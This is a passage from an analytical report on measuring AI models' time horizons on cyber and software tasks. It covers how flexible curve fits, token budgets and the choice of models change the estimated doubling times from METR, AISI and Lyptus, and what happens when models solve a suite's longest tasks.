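All the logistic versions so far assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found the flat region between two and 30 minutes in METR's data by dropping this assumption. They replaced log₂ *t* in the formula with a function *f*(log₂ *t*), which they fitted to the results as a *spline*, a curve made of smoothly joined pieces. They required only that *f* never fall. All AI models shared the same *f* and the same steepness.

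A second version allowed tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. Each task's difficulty was the value of *f* for its human time plus two random deviations, one for its family and one for the task itself. This version also accounted for repeated attempts at a task tending to end the same way.

Both versions produced the flat region, with difficulty rising almost evenly elsewhere. To check whether the flexible curve was just fitting noise, the researchers divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Both versions predicted better than the ordinary logistic curve on all 12 measures used. This evidence comes from pooling the models, because the results for most individual models are too noisy to separate the methods.

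Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly those from the GPT-4 era. Some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, all three methods gave nearly the same success curves. The flat region therefore matters more for the earlier part of the trend than for the latest software horizons.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that difficulty rises by one unit per doubling of human time, but by only 0.2 units per doubling between two and 30 minutes, and that the ability of the best models grows by one unit every six months. Their horizon would take four months to rise from three to 30 minutes, and another 20 months to rise from 30 minutes to five hours. The doubling time would be 1.2 months below 30 minutes and six months above, even though ability grew steadily throughout. Anyone who infers an acceleration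 from horizons has to consider that uneven difficulty could produce one.

The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it would also enter the flat region later. When it reaches 16 minutes, the 50% horizon may already be over an hour and growing at the normal rate. For a while, the two horizons would have different doubling times for the same models.

Nguyen and Fithian don't explain why the region is flat. It may be partly because human time includes work that has little to do with a task's difficulty. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 timed attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR's suite also combines several collections of tasks. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed that success drops suddenly at one minute, where a collection of very short tasks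 ends and another begins.

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) supports the assumption that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. It estimated task difficulty from AI results alone, then compared it with human time. On 170 METR tasks, a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of time explained 81% of the variation. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

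The two findings are compatible. METR's tasks range from about one second to 30 hours, which is almost 17 doublings, and the flat region covers fewer than four of them. A straight line can fit the whole range well and still be wrong in the middle. Nguyen and Fithian also found that human time predicts difficulty well across the whole suite.

They also found that METR's trend may be a better measure of ability than of time. Their second version estimates each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.996. Their own corrected horizons matched less closely. The ordinary logistic curve assumes that difficulty rises evenly over the whole range, so its horizons mostly reflect a model's ability, and their values in minutes can be wrong in the flat region. METR's chart is still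 good evidence that models improved steadily, but any particular horizon between two and 30 minutes needs careful interpretation.

### What carries over to cyber tasks

Cyber suites probably don't have a flat region in the same place, because their tasks are different and are timed differently. A suite made from competition puzzles and short command-line exercises could have a flat or steep region where one collection gives way to the other. Distortions in first-blood times could also create one.

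Evaluators also cannot assume that human time predicts difficulty equally well in every field. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier METR work that found only a weak relationship for tasks about understanding videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant work. There is some encouraging evidence for cyber tasks. Liu and colleagues used the scale they had fitted to METR's tasks to predict human times for Cybench, and report that the predictions agreed well with the available human times. But they left out every task that no model had solved, so the comparison covers only the easier part of the collection. It also reuses a straight line fitted to METR's tasks, so it does not test whether difficulty rises evenly among cyber tasks.

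The same method could be used to check cyber suites. Evaluators could use the results for each task to estimate its difficulty for AI, then plot that difficulty against the time the task takes humans. Where the plot is flat, a longer horizon would mean little extra ability. If the points are widely scattered, human time would be a poor guide to difficulty. The check would be most valuable for long tasks, which are the ones cyber suites have the fewest of. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the same straight line to continue for tasks longer than those in today's suites, and they warn that the curve could turn flat or steep again.

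## How the token budget changes the result

Evaluators stop each attempt when it reaches a token limit, and they count the task as failed even if the model would have solved it with more tokens. The measured success rates therefore depend on the token budget, and so does the time horizon fitted to them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (mid-2026) reports that a recent model's 80% horizon on cyber tasks was around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and around four hours with 50 million.

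The fitted curve *p*(*t*) should be written *p*(*t*, *C*, *s*), because it also depends on the token budget *C* and the scaffold *s*. The same model can therefore have several cyber horizons, even on the same tasks and at the same success rate.

### Tokens, steps and scaffolds

AISI's token budgets cover everything a model reads and writes during an attempt. Reading usually makes up most of the total, because the scaffold feeds the model the whole record of the attempt at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, then after 50 steps the record is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read about 2.5 million tokens in total. After 100 steps, it has read about 10 million.

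A scaffold can slow this growth through *compaction*, in which the model replaces the earlier part of the record with a summary. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper by AISI researchers, used compaction whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. In the example above, doing the same with short summaries would let 50 million tokens cover about 750 steps instead of about 220.

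The scaffold also determines whether a model can try again after a wrong answer. On the paper's five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, allowing repeated submissions raised success by 6 to 17 percentage points. On the cyber tasks, the scaffold showed models whether they had succeeded, which is realistic because CTF players also find out immediately whether a flag is right.

Models and their scaffolds also differ in how they use these chances. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of long software security tasks, compared OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. On one piece of software, Codex with GPT-5.5 submitted 100 candidate solutions and Claude Code submitted 927. Codex needed only one submission for nearly all the tasks it solved there, but on another piece of software Claude Code solved nine tasks that Codex missed. The two agents used different models and scaffolds, so the comparison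 can't separate the effects of each.

### Why AISI stops at 2.5 million tokens

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which makes their results comparable and produces the failures needed to fit the curve used to estimate the horizon. AISI explained in May 2026 that without this limit, the newest models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated.

Results under the token limit understate what models can do, and a serious user could afford to exceed it. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), an attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model.

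A horizon measured at 2.5 million tokens is therefore best used to compare models tested under the same limit. AISI kept that limit so it could compare open-weight models with closed ones on 70 of its narrow cyber tasks.

### GPT-5.3 Codex with five times the tokens

Lyptus Research ran its main study with a budget of two million tokens, then tested GPT-5.3 Codex with a larger one. The Decoder reports that the model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours with ten million tokens. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the unsigned summary of the study, Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed.

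Rerunning only the failed tasks favours the model, because each one got a second attempt as well as a larger budget, and some would have succeeded on a second attempt even without the extra tokens. Keeping the earlier successes is fair, since an attempt that succeeds within two million tokens also succeeds within ten million.

The fitted curve can be used to estimate roughly how large this advantage could be, assuming the steepness typical of software tasks (a *β* of 0.6). If the outcomes of repeated attempts were independent, a second attempt at every failed task would by itself raise a 3.1-hour horizon to about 8.6 hours. But repeated attempts usually end the same way. If the model instead behaved as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks near its horizon, always solving a third of the tasks, never solving another third, and solving the rest about half the time, the second attempt would raise the horizon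 only to about 4.6 hours. In that case, the extra tokens would still have more than doubled the horizon.

The 10.5-hour figure could also correspond to a somewhat different budget, because a model that fails with two million tokens and then gets ten million more has had up to 12 million tokens across two attempts. Someone who can check a flag and try again could realistically use tokens this way.

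*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends a cleaner test: running the model once with the large budget, then counting which successes came before a smaller limit. Chance differences between separate runs then can't affect the comparison. AISI's mid-2026 study used this method, counting an attempt as a success at 2.5 million tokens only if the model had solved the task by then. The remaining weakness is that a model might work differently if it were told it had a smaller budget.

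### Which tasks benefit from more tokens

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes AISI's study of seven benchmarks, which used five attempts per task in each condition and much larger token budgets than most published tests allow. The last column shows the average gain from exceeding the largest commonly used budget or, for the two cyber benchmarks, how many models were still improving at the limit.

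| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Token limit | Effect of a larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 86 | 10 million | +1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | 30 million | +0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 12 | 10 million | +11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic questions | 100 | 5 million | +11.9 points |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 100 | 10 million | +0.3 points |
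| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Hacking | 71 | 50 million | 10 of 10 models still improving |
| The Last Ones | Hacking a simulated network | 1 | 100 million | 3 of 5 models still improving |

The paper counts a model as "still improving" if its success rate rises by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured between half the limit and the limit itself. This is a low threshold, because with 71 tasks and five attempts at each, two successes after 25 million tokens are enough to meet it.

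Other results show larger gains on cyber tasks than this bar requires. In the March study, about 8% of AISI's tasks, or roughly six, were solved only when the budget rose from ten million to 50 million tokens. The average success rate rose by a roughly constant number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found a similar pattern on cyber ranges, with no plateau.

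Newer models gained more from larger token budgets. AISI carried out the March study with Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking abilities. On its own tasks, Irregular gave models up to 1,000 turns per attempt. In both AISI's and Irregular's results, models released before November 2025 gained less at high budgets, while those released that month kept improving. AISI could not say exactly how much the scaffold contributed, but the models it compared used the same type of scaffold, so at least part of the difference came from the models.

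*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* divides progress between model generations into solving more tasks, solving them more reliably and needing fewer tokens. On the cyber tasks, newer models improved in all three respects. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

Some failed attempts would still fail with more tokens. In *SEC-bench Pro*, failed attempts used more tokens than successful ones (over twice as many for GPT-5.5), and most failed attempts ended before the time limit. In many of them, the model had presumably taken a wrong approach or given up.

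One long attempt may be little better than several short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that after the first few compactions, coding agents gained no more from extra tokens than they would from independent new attempts. Human experts in programming contests improved faster than that as they spent more time on a problem. If hacking agents behave like the coding agents, a large token budget mostly gives them the equivalent of more attempts.

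### The longest task that fits under a limit

AISI also compared the tokens a task requires with the time it takes a person. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, it took the cheapest successful attempt by any model. On both sets, the number of tokens *N* followed a *power law*:

*N*(*t*) = *k* · *t*^*γ*

Here *t* is the human time in hours, *k* is the number of tokens needed for a one-hour task, and *γ* describes how quickly the number of tokens rises with task length. AISI puts *γ* at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If *γ* is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens.

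A task fits within a budget *C* if *k* · *t*^*γ* is no greater than *C*. The longest task that fits is therefore:

*t*ₘₐₓ = (*C*/*k*)^(1/*γ*)

The table assumes that a one-hour task needs one million tokens. It includes a third, higher exponent because AISI's own examples point to one.

| Token budget | *γ* = 0.7 | *γ* = 1 | *γ* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 3.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 1.8 hours |
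| 10 million | 27 hours | 10 hours | 4.6 hours |
| 50 million | 267 hours | 50 hours | 13.6 hours |

In AISI's examples, a one-minute task uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. From a minute to a 40-hour week, human time rises 2,400-fold and token use rises at least 100,000-fold. That implies an exponent of about 1.5 or more, well above the fitted range. The fit describes the attempts that used the fewest tokens, so the examples may describe more typical attempts, whose token use could rise faster with task length.

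The higher exponent also fits the measured horizons better. According to AISI, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the current frontier's 80% horizon about sevenfold, from roughly two hours to 14 hours. An exponent of 1.5 predicts a 7.4-fold increase, while 1.0 predicts 20-fold and 0.7 predicts 72-fold. The agreement with 1.5 could be a coincidence, because a horizon also reflects failures unrelated to the budget. Still, the comparison shows that the fitted exponent can't be used on its own to convert a horizon from one budget to another.

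For individual tasks too, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found only a modest correlation between token use and human difficulty ratings across 500 coding tasks. About 7% of the tasks rated as taking under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour. Very few of the tasks were longer than four hours, so the range is much narrower than in AISI's study, which makes a trend harder to see.

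### How Mythos Preview solved the longest tasks

Claude Mythos Preview's results appear to contradict the power law. At one million tokens per hour and an exponent of 1, an eight-hour task should need eight million tokens. Yet AISI gave Mythos Preview a limit of 2.5 million tokens and reports that it solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and it solved the last one every time once AISI removed the limit, so the limit had clearly caused its earlier failures on that task.

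The contradiction disappears if *k* is smaller for newer models. A model that solves AISI's 12-hour task with 2.5 million tokens would need at most about 210,000 tokens for a one-hour task if *γ* is 1, or 440,000 if *γ* is 0.7, compared with the one million assumed in the table.

There is evidence that *k* has fallen. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* analysed token efficiency on six benchmarks and found the largest improvement between generations on AISI's cyber tasks, where the models tested included Mythos Preview. The saving also seemed greater on harder tasks, although this pattern was less stable when the researchers compared only tasks that every model could solve. They counted only the tokens that models wrote. If newer models also take fewer steps, they save even more on the tokens they read.

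Efficiency is therefore a likely explanation, but the size of its effect is unknown because AISI gives no token counts for Mythos Preview's attempts at the six tasks. The paper also attributes progress across its benchmarks mainly to models solving more tasks and solving them more reliably.

The six tasks may also be easier for models than their length suggests. If the 80% horizon with 2.5 million tokens is about two hours, a curve with *β* = 0.6 predicts success on only about half of tasks that are eight to 12 hours long. Success on all six would then be very surprising, unless Mythos Preview is far ahead of the trend AISI may have used to estimate the two hours.

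The number of tokens a model needs also depends on the kind of task. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, compared with 12 hours for the longest narrow task. But no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, at least 12 times as many as Mythos Preview needed for the 12-hour task.

### Does a fixed limit distort the doubling time?

AISI's token limit makes progress look slower because it shortens the horizons of newer models by a larger factor than those of older ones. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

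These figures imply that the budget mattered much less a year earlier. If the horizon doubles every 80 days with 2.5 million tokens and every 50 days with 50 million, the ratio between the two horizons doubles every 133 days. If that ratio is seven today, it was about one a year ago, when the extra tokens would have made almost no difference. AISI and Irregular found broadly the same for older models, although those models did gain something from the extra tokens.

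In principle, a fixed token limit could also make progress look faster than it is. When the budget is the main constraint, the longest solvable task is (*C*/*k*)^(1/*γ*). If *k* halves every *D* months, this length doubles every *γD* months, even if the models could solve no more tasks than before with unlimited tokens. The trend measured under a fixed limit therefore reflects gains in both ability and token efficiency. AISI's comparison suggests that, over the past year, the limit made progress look slower overall.

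Changing the token limit partway through a series would distort the trend more than keeping it too low throughout. An evaluator who tested older models with 2.5 million tokens and newer ones with 50 million would count the resulting rise in time horizon, from two hours to 14, as improvement in the models. That rise is 2.8 doublings, which would take 13 months at AISI's earlier rate of 4.7 months per doubling.

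The direction of the bias is better established than its size. The 60% estimate is based on one year of models, and the 14-hour horizon is longer than the longest task in AISI's suite in May, which was 12 hours. AISI then considered it impossible to calculate horizons without the token limit. It later obtained values for 50 million tokens by adding a penalty to the logistic fit, which keeps the curve from taking extreme shapes when a model has few failures. Because the models failed so few long tasks, the result depends heavily on that penalty and on the assumed shape of the curve.

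## Doubling times: what the studies found

Estimates of how fast the cyber horizon doubles range from under five months to almost ten. They differ in their tasks, models and years, but all of them come from the same calculation. Evaluators plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates, with the horizons on a logarithmic scale, and find the straight line that fits the points best:

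log₂ *H*(*d*) = *a* + *s* · *d*

Here *d* is the release date in months from some starting point, *H*(*d*) is the horizon the line gives for the best models of that date, *a* is the line's height at the start, and *s* is its slope in doublings per month. The doubling time is the inverse of the slope, *D* = 1/*s*.

Suppose four models come out six months apart, with horizons of 4, 8, 20 and 32 minutes. Their base-2 logarithms are 2, 3, 4.3 and 5, and the best-fit line through them rises by 0.172 doublings per month, so the doubling time is 5.8 months. Using only the first and last models would give three doublings in 18 months, or a doubling time of six months.

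If the time horizon doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*D*) per year. With a doubling time of eight months, it grows 2.8-fold in one year and 8-fold in two. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it grows 5.9-fold in one year and 34-fold in two.

### Which models count

AISI and Peters both fit their trends only to the most capable models of their time, because cheap or small models would lower the trend line. Peters used the seven of his nine models that he marked as state of the art. He left out o4-mini, a small OpenAI model that scored slightly higher than the two flagship models he kept from 2025. He found no errors in the logs and attributed its lead to chance. He had also used o4-mini to grade all 362 command-line tasks, so it graded its own answers there. Including it would hardly have changed the trend, because its lead was small.

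A model's release date is only a rough guide to when it reached a given ability, because its ability can change without a new release. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one did clearly better on cyber tasks. A dating error of a month or two makes little difference to a trend over six years, but it can matter for one over 15 months.

METR also leaves out any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, which excludes some of the strongest models. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents are changing the software business, follows the same rule when it fits its own lines to METR's data. Models above that limit therefore can't shorten the estimated doubling time.

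### Five estimates for hacking

Three groups have published cyber doubling times with enough detail to compare them.

| Study | Tasks | Models | Success rate | Limit per attempt | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 552 in five collections | Seven, from 2019 to June 2025 | 50% | 15 or 25 tool uses on CTF tasks | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Narrow cyber suite | The best since early 2023 | 50% and 80% | Not stated | 8 months | 2.8 times |
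| AISI, February 2026 | Narrow cyber suite | The best since late 2024 | 80% | 2.5 million tokens | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, April 2026 | 291 | The best since 2019 | 50% | 2 million tokens | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, April 2026 | 291 | The best since 2024 | 50% | 2 million tokens | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

The duration of some cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles every eight months, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The executive summary of AISI's Trends Report describes this as "performance in some areas" doubling, which could be misread as a doubling of success rates. The eight-month figure fits the horizons in the Trends Report, which rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. Doubling every eight months for 30 months multiplies a horizon by about 13, which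 would lengthen a five-minute horizon to 67 minutes.

AISI's second estimate starts later than its first, with the first *reasoning models* in late 2024. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes AISI's chart, on which o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are among the oldest models. The drop from eight months to 4.7 therefore reflects both newer models and a later starting date. The success rate probably didn't cause the drop, because the November estimate was the same at 50% and 80%.

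Lyptus' two estimates come from one set of results. Clark lists seven public collections in the study: the five that Peters had used, plus CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which consist of weaknesses found in real software. Peters had announced this addition in November 2025, because every long task in his first study came from a competition. He also planned to run each model three to five times per task instead of once. Clark describes the 291 tasks as a new dataset alongside the seven collections, while The Decoder gives 291 as the study's total. If The Decoder is right, Lyptus used about half as many tasks as Peters had.

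Peters and Lyptus each tested only three models from before 2024 (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5), so the first half of each long trend depends on three points. In Peters' study, 27 months separate GPT-3.5 from the next model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters wanted to include GPT-4, but its developer had withdrawn it, along with many other older models.

### How far one model can move the line

With so few points, a single unusual model can change the slope. AISI tested for this by refitting the line with each model left out in turn. In the example with four invented models, the doubling time would range from 5.2 months without the last model to 6.0 months without the first. AISI's own range was 4.1 to 5.0 months, or yearly growth of 7.6 to 5.3 times, so no single model is responsible for the result.

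The check covers only the models released before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both of which later exceeded the trend. It also can't detect an error that all the models share. If AISI's experts had overestimated the times for the long tasks, every refitted line would contain the same mistake. *The Customer Is the Builder* goes further with METR's software data by drawing random sets of models 10,000 times, so that some sets lack several models. Its ranges show how much the result depends on which models are included but, like AISI's check, leave out any uncertainty about the tasks.

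Peters gives no range for his five-month doubling time, but he reports an *R*² of 0.94, which means that his fitted line accounts for 94% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Because the line covers more than 13 doublings, points can lie far from it without lowering *R*² much. With his release dates, an *R*² of 0.94 means that a typical model's horizon is above or below the line by a factor of 2.5. A standard 95% interval for the doubling time would then run from roughly 3.9 to 7 months.

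Lyptus' doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 falls inside that interval, but its figure of 9.8 months since 2019 is well outside it. Random scatter alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two long trends, although they share a starting year, an author and most of their task collections.

### Why Peters and Lyptus differ twofold

The two trends differ most in GPT-2's horizon. Peters used the version that OpenAI released in November 2019, 67 months before his newest model. With one doubling every five months, a six-minute horizon at the end of that period implies one of about 0.03 seconds at the start, which is too short for anyone to read a task. In Lyptus' study, according to The Decoder, GPT-2 has a horizon of 30 seconds, about 900 times as long.

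The next table shows how much the doubling time depends on GPT-2's horizon. Each row starts from a different horizon for GPT-2 and ends at Lyptus' 3.2 hours for February 2026. The middle row uses the two seconds that Kwa and colleagues found on software tasks.

| GPT-2's horizon | Doublings to reach 3.2 hours | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 8.6 | 8.7 months |
| 2 seconds | 12.5 | 6.0 months |
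| 0.03 seconds | 18.5 | 4.0 months |

The first row gives 8.7 months instead of Lyptus' 9.8 because it uses only the first and last models. Clark quotes Lyptus as saying that the newest models in its study lie above both trend lines, so a line through all the models rises more slowly than one through just the first and last. The start date also matters, since counting from February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, would give 9.8 months, though the exact match may be a coincidence.

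GPT-2 has a similar influence on Peters' trend. If all seven of his models lay exactly on the five-month line, moving GPT-2 alone from 0.03 to 30 seconds would raise the doubling time to 8.6 months. The oldest model affects the slope most because it is farthest from the middle of the period.

Part of the shift in GPT-2's horizon probably comes from the new human times. Peters wrote or collected many tasks that he thought would take an expert a few seconds. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the unsigned summary of the Lyptus study, gives longer times for the short tasks and a narrower overall range. The rough calculation in the section on human task time gives a *b* of about 0.7 for the new times across the five collections. Dividing Peters' five-month doubling time by 0.7 gives about seven months. But if his best models' horizons stayed near six minutes, a seven-month doubling time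 would still give GPT-2 a horizon of about half a second.

The rest of the gap may come from extrapolating the fitted curve beyond the range of task lengths. The shortest tasks in Peters' collections take about a second, or half a second by his own summary, so a horizon of 0.03 seconds is far below anything he tested. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not use tools, and he gave both models a score of zero on all 190 CTF tasks without running them. Their horizons therefore depend on their scores on command-line tasks and on where the fitted curve reaches 50%, which may be outside the range of task lengths.

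Such an extrapolation is very sensitive to the curve's steepness, *β*. Suppose that an old model solves 10% of ten-second tasks. Its curve reaches 50% at 0.8 seconds if *β* is 0.6, but at 0.06 seconds if *β* is 0.3. A small change to the tasks or the fitting method could therefore change GPT-2's estimated time horizon by a factor of ten or more.

The newer models in the Lyptus study can't explain its slower trend, because they lie above the trend line and so shorten the doubling time. Repeated runs also seem an unlikely cause, since they reduce random variation without favouring old models over new ones.

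The newer tasks and longer human times also raised the recent horizons. Projecting back from 3.2 hours at one doubling every 5.7 months gives the best models of June 2025 a horizon of about 1.2 hours, twelve times the six minutes in Peters' study. For GPT-2, the difference was 900-fold. Because Lyptus raised the start of the trend far more than the end, its line is flatter. Joining the two studies into one series would also be a mistake, since going from six minutes to 3.2 hours in eight months would imply a doubling every seven weeks.

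For the period since 2019, Lyptus' doubling time of 9.8 months is probably closer to the truth than Peters' five months, because professionals calibrated its human times and its starting horizon is long enough for a person to time. But that starting horizon, 30 seconds for GPT-2, is surprisingly high, at 15 times the model's horizon on METR's software tasks. The true doubling time could be anywhere between the two estimates. The trend since 2024 is more reliable because it leaves out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

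### What the difference means for a projection

*The Customer Is the Builder* converts a trend into dates by calculating when it reaches a working day of eight hours, a week of 40 hours, a month of 167 hours or a year of 2,000 hours. The same method works with Lyptus' figures, where going from 3.2 hours to 40 hours takes 3.6 doublings. At 5.7 months per doubling, models would reach a 40-hour horizon in about 21 months, around November 2027. At 9.8 months per doubling, they would take three years, until early 2029.

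Peters similarly projects that the horizon could grow from six minutes to a full week in a little over five years. At five months per doubling, it would take only 3.6 years to reach a 40-hour working week and 4.5 years to reach a 168-hour calendar week. His projection fits a calendar week and a doubling time of about 5.8 months, which he may have rounded down to five. At 5.8 months, GPT-2's horizon would be about a tenth of a second, still shorter than any of his tasks.

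These dates assume the line continues. AISI calls its exponential an imperfect model and says it is not a prediction. *The Customer Is the Builder* tests such a line for software by fitting it only to older models and checking how well it predicts newer ones. It also notes that a line that worked in the past may still fail in the future.

### The same progress can give different doubling times

The doubling time also depends on the steepness of the success curve. According to the fitted curve, a model's log-odds of solving a task of length *t* are *β*(log₂ *H*₅₀ − log₂ *t*). If the horizon doubles every *D* months, the log-odds for tasks of any fixed length rise by *β*/*D* per month. Calling this monthly rise *g* gives:

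*D* = *β*/*g*

AISI's Trends Report provides numbers for a rough example. The models it tested completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025. The log-odds rose by about 2.2 in roughly 20 months, so *g* is 0.11. This same rise would mean a doubling time of 5.5 months if *β* is 0.6, which is typical of software tasks, but 8.2 months if *β* is 0.9 and 2.7 months if it is 0.3.

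Apprentice-level tasks vary in length, so the example can't show how steep AISI's curves are, but it does show why doubling times from different kinds of work need careful comparison. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) estimates a doubling time of 2.7 months for ordinary office tasks, using more than 17,000 evaluations by people who do such work. Clark quotes the researchers' finding that success falls surprisingly slowly as office tasks get longer. On such a flat curve, a small rise in success moves the 50% point a long way, so the estimate doesn't mean that AI is improving at office work twice as fast as at hacking.

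The researchers therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, which is less sensitive to the slope. Success rates are also more useful for finding out how many more hacking tasks a new model can solve, while the doubling time is more useful for finding out how long those tasks are.

### Is hacking improving faster than software work?

METR originally estimated that the time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months. It has since replaced that series with Time Horizon 1.1, which uses the same method on a larger set of tasks. The January 2026 post *Time Horizon 1.1* gives doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, equivalent to growth by factors of 3.6, 6.9 and 17 a year. As with Lyptus' results, a later starting date gives a shorter doubling time.

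AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's 80% horizons, starting with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It found 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and four months with it. The table pairs each of these software estimates with the most similar hacking estimate.

| Models released | Success rate | Hacking | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to the first half of 2025 | 50% | 5 months (Peters) | 7 months (Kwa and colleagues) |
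| Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months (Lyptus) | 6.4 months (METR) |
| Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months (Lyptus) | 2.9 months (METR) |
| Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months (AISI) | 4.2 months (AISI, from METR's data) |

AI is improving faster at hacking than at software work in the first row, more slowly in the next two and at nearly the same rate in the last. The first row is the weakest evidence because Peters' starting point is so uncertain. The last row is the best comparison because AISI calculated both figures for the same success rate and roughly the same period. Its software figure falls inside AISI's range of 4.1 to 5.0 months for hacking, so the data show no clear difference between the two rates.

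AISI and Lyptus both set tight token limits, which hold back newer models more than older ones, while METR checks whether its models had enough tokens. With looser limits, the doubling times for hacking would probably be shorter. That might explain part of the gap between Lyptus' 5.7 months and METR's 2.9 months, and AISI's comparison could then show AI improving faster at hacking than at software.

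The two software doubling times for recent models, 2.9 and 4.2 months, differ even though both come from METR's tests. Most of the gap may come from the success rate used. In early METR data, the 50% horizon was about five times as long as the 80% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR's figures after its March correction were about 12 hours at 50% and just over one hour at 80%, a ratio of roughly ten. The 50% horizon thus doubled about one more time than the 80% horizon over this period.

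About 17 months passed between o1-preview and Opus 4.6. At 4.2 months per doubling, the 80% horizon would have doubled four times. The 50% horizon would then have doubled five times, or once every 3.4 months, which accounts for more than half of the gap. The different starting dates and models could explain the rest. METR published the 89-day figure before its March correction, which would add only a few days.

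Because the ratio is widening, the doubling times at 50% and 80% success, which were nearly equal in the 2025 studies, may differ for newer models. This could be because these models really are less dependable on short tasks, or because a few careless failures flatten the fitted curve. Nobody has published a cyber doubling time at both success rates for models from 2026, so AISI's 4.7 months at 80% and Lyptus' 5.7 months at 50% may differ only because the success rates do.

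### Newer estimates

In its mid-2026 study of token budgets, AISI estimated doubling times of 67 to 91 days (2.2 to 3 months) with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. That is between half and two thirds of the February estimate at the same limit, and implies 16- to 44-fold growth per year.

AISI's estimate of 4.7 months uses only models from before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, whereas the newer study presumably includes both. A strong model at the end of a short period has a large effect on the slope. If a fifth model with a horizon of 256 minutes joined the four in the earlier example, six months after the last one, the doubling time would fall from 5.8 months to 4.3. Fitting only the last three models would give 3.3 months.

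AISI's other publications from the second half of 2026 don't show which figure is better. Its comparison of open-weight and closed models reports average success rates, which don't give a doubling time without the human time for each task. The December statement quoted by The Straits Times didn't include a new fit. The most recent estimate of the doubling time for hacking is therefore 67 to 91 days, and it depends heavily on models that solve nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's suite.

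## When models solve the longest tasks

A suite reaches its *ceiling* when models solve nearly all of its longest tasks. The results then put a lower bound on the models' time horizon, but no longer an upper bound.

### Why a horizon needs failures

To fit the curve, a program looks for the horizon that makes the observed results most likely. If a model succeeds on *n* tasks and fails none, the likelihood is the product of the predicted success rates:

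*L*(*H*₅₀) = *p*(*t*₁) · *p*(*t*₂) · … · *p*(*t*ₙ)

If a model solves every task, every factor in the likelihood rises with *H*₅₀, so the best fit is an infinite horizon. A failure contributes the factor 1 − *p*(*t*), which falls as *H*₅₀ rises and so lowers the estimate.

Suppose that a model gets one attempt at each of six ten-hour tasks and solves them all. With a steepness *β* of 0.6, different horizons give these chances of that result:

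| 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Chance of solving all six |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 2 hours | 2% |
| 40 hours | 8 hours | 21% |
| 160 hours | 32 hours | 59% |
| 640 hours | 129 hours | 85% |
| 2,560 hours | 516 hours | 95% |

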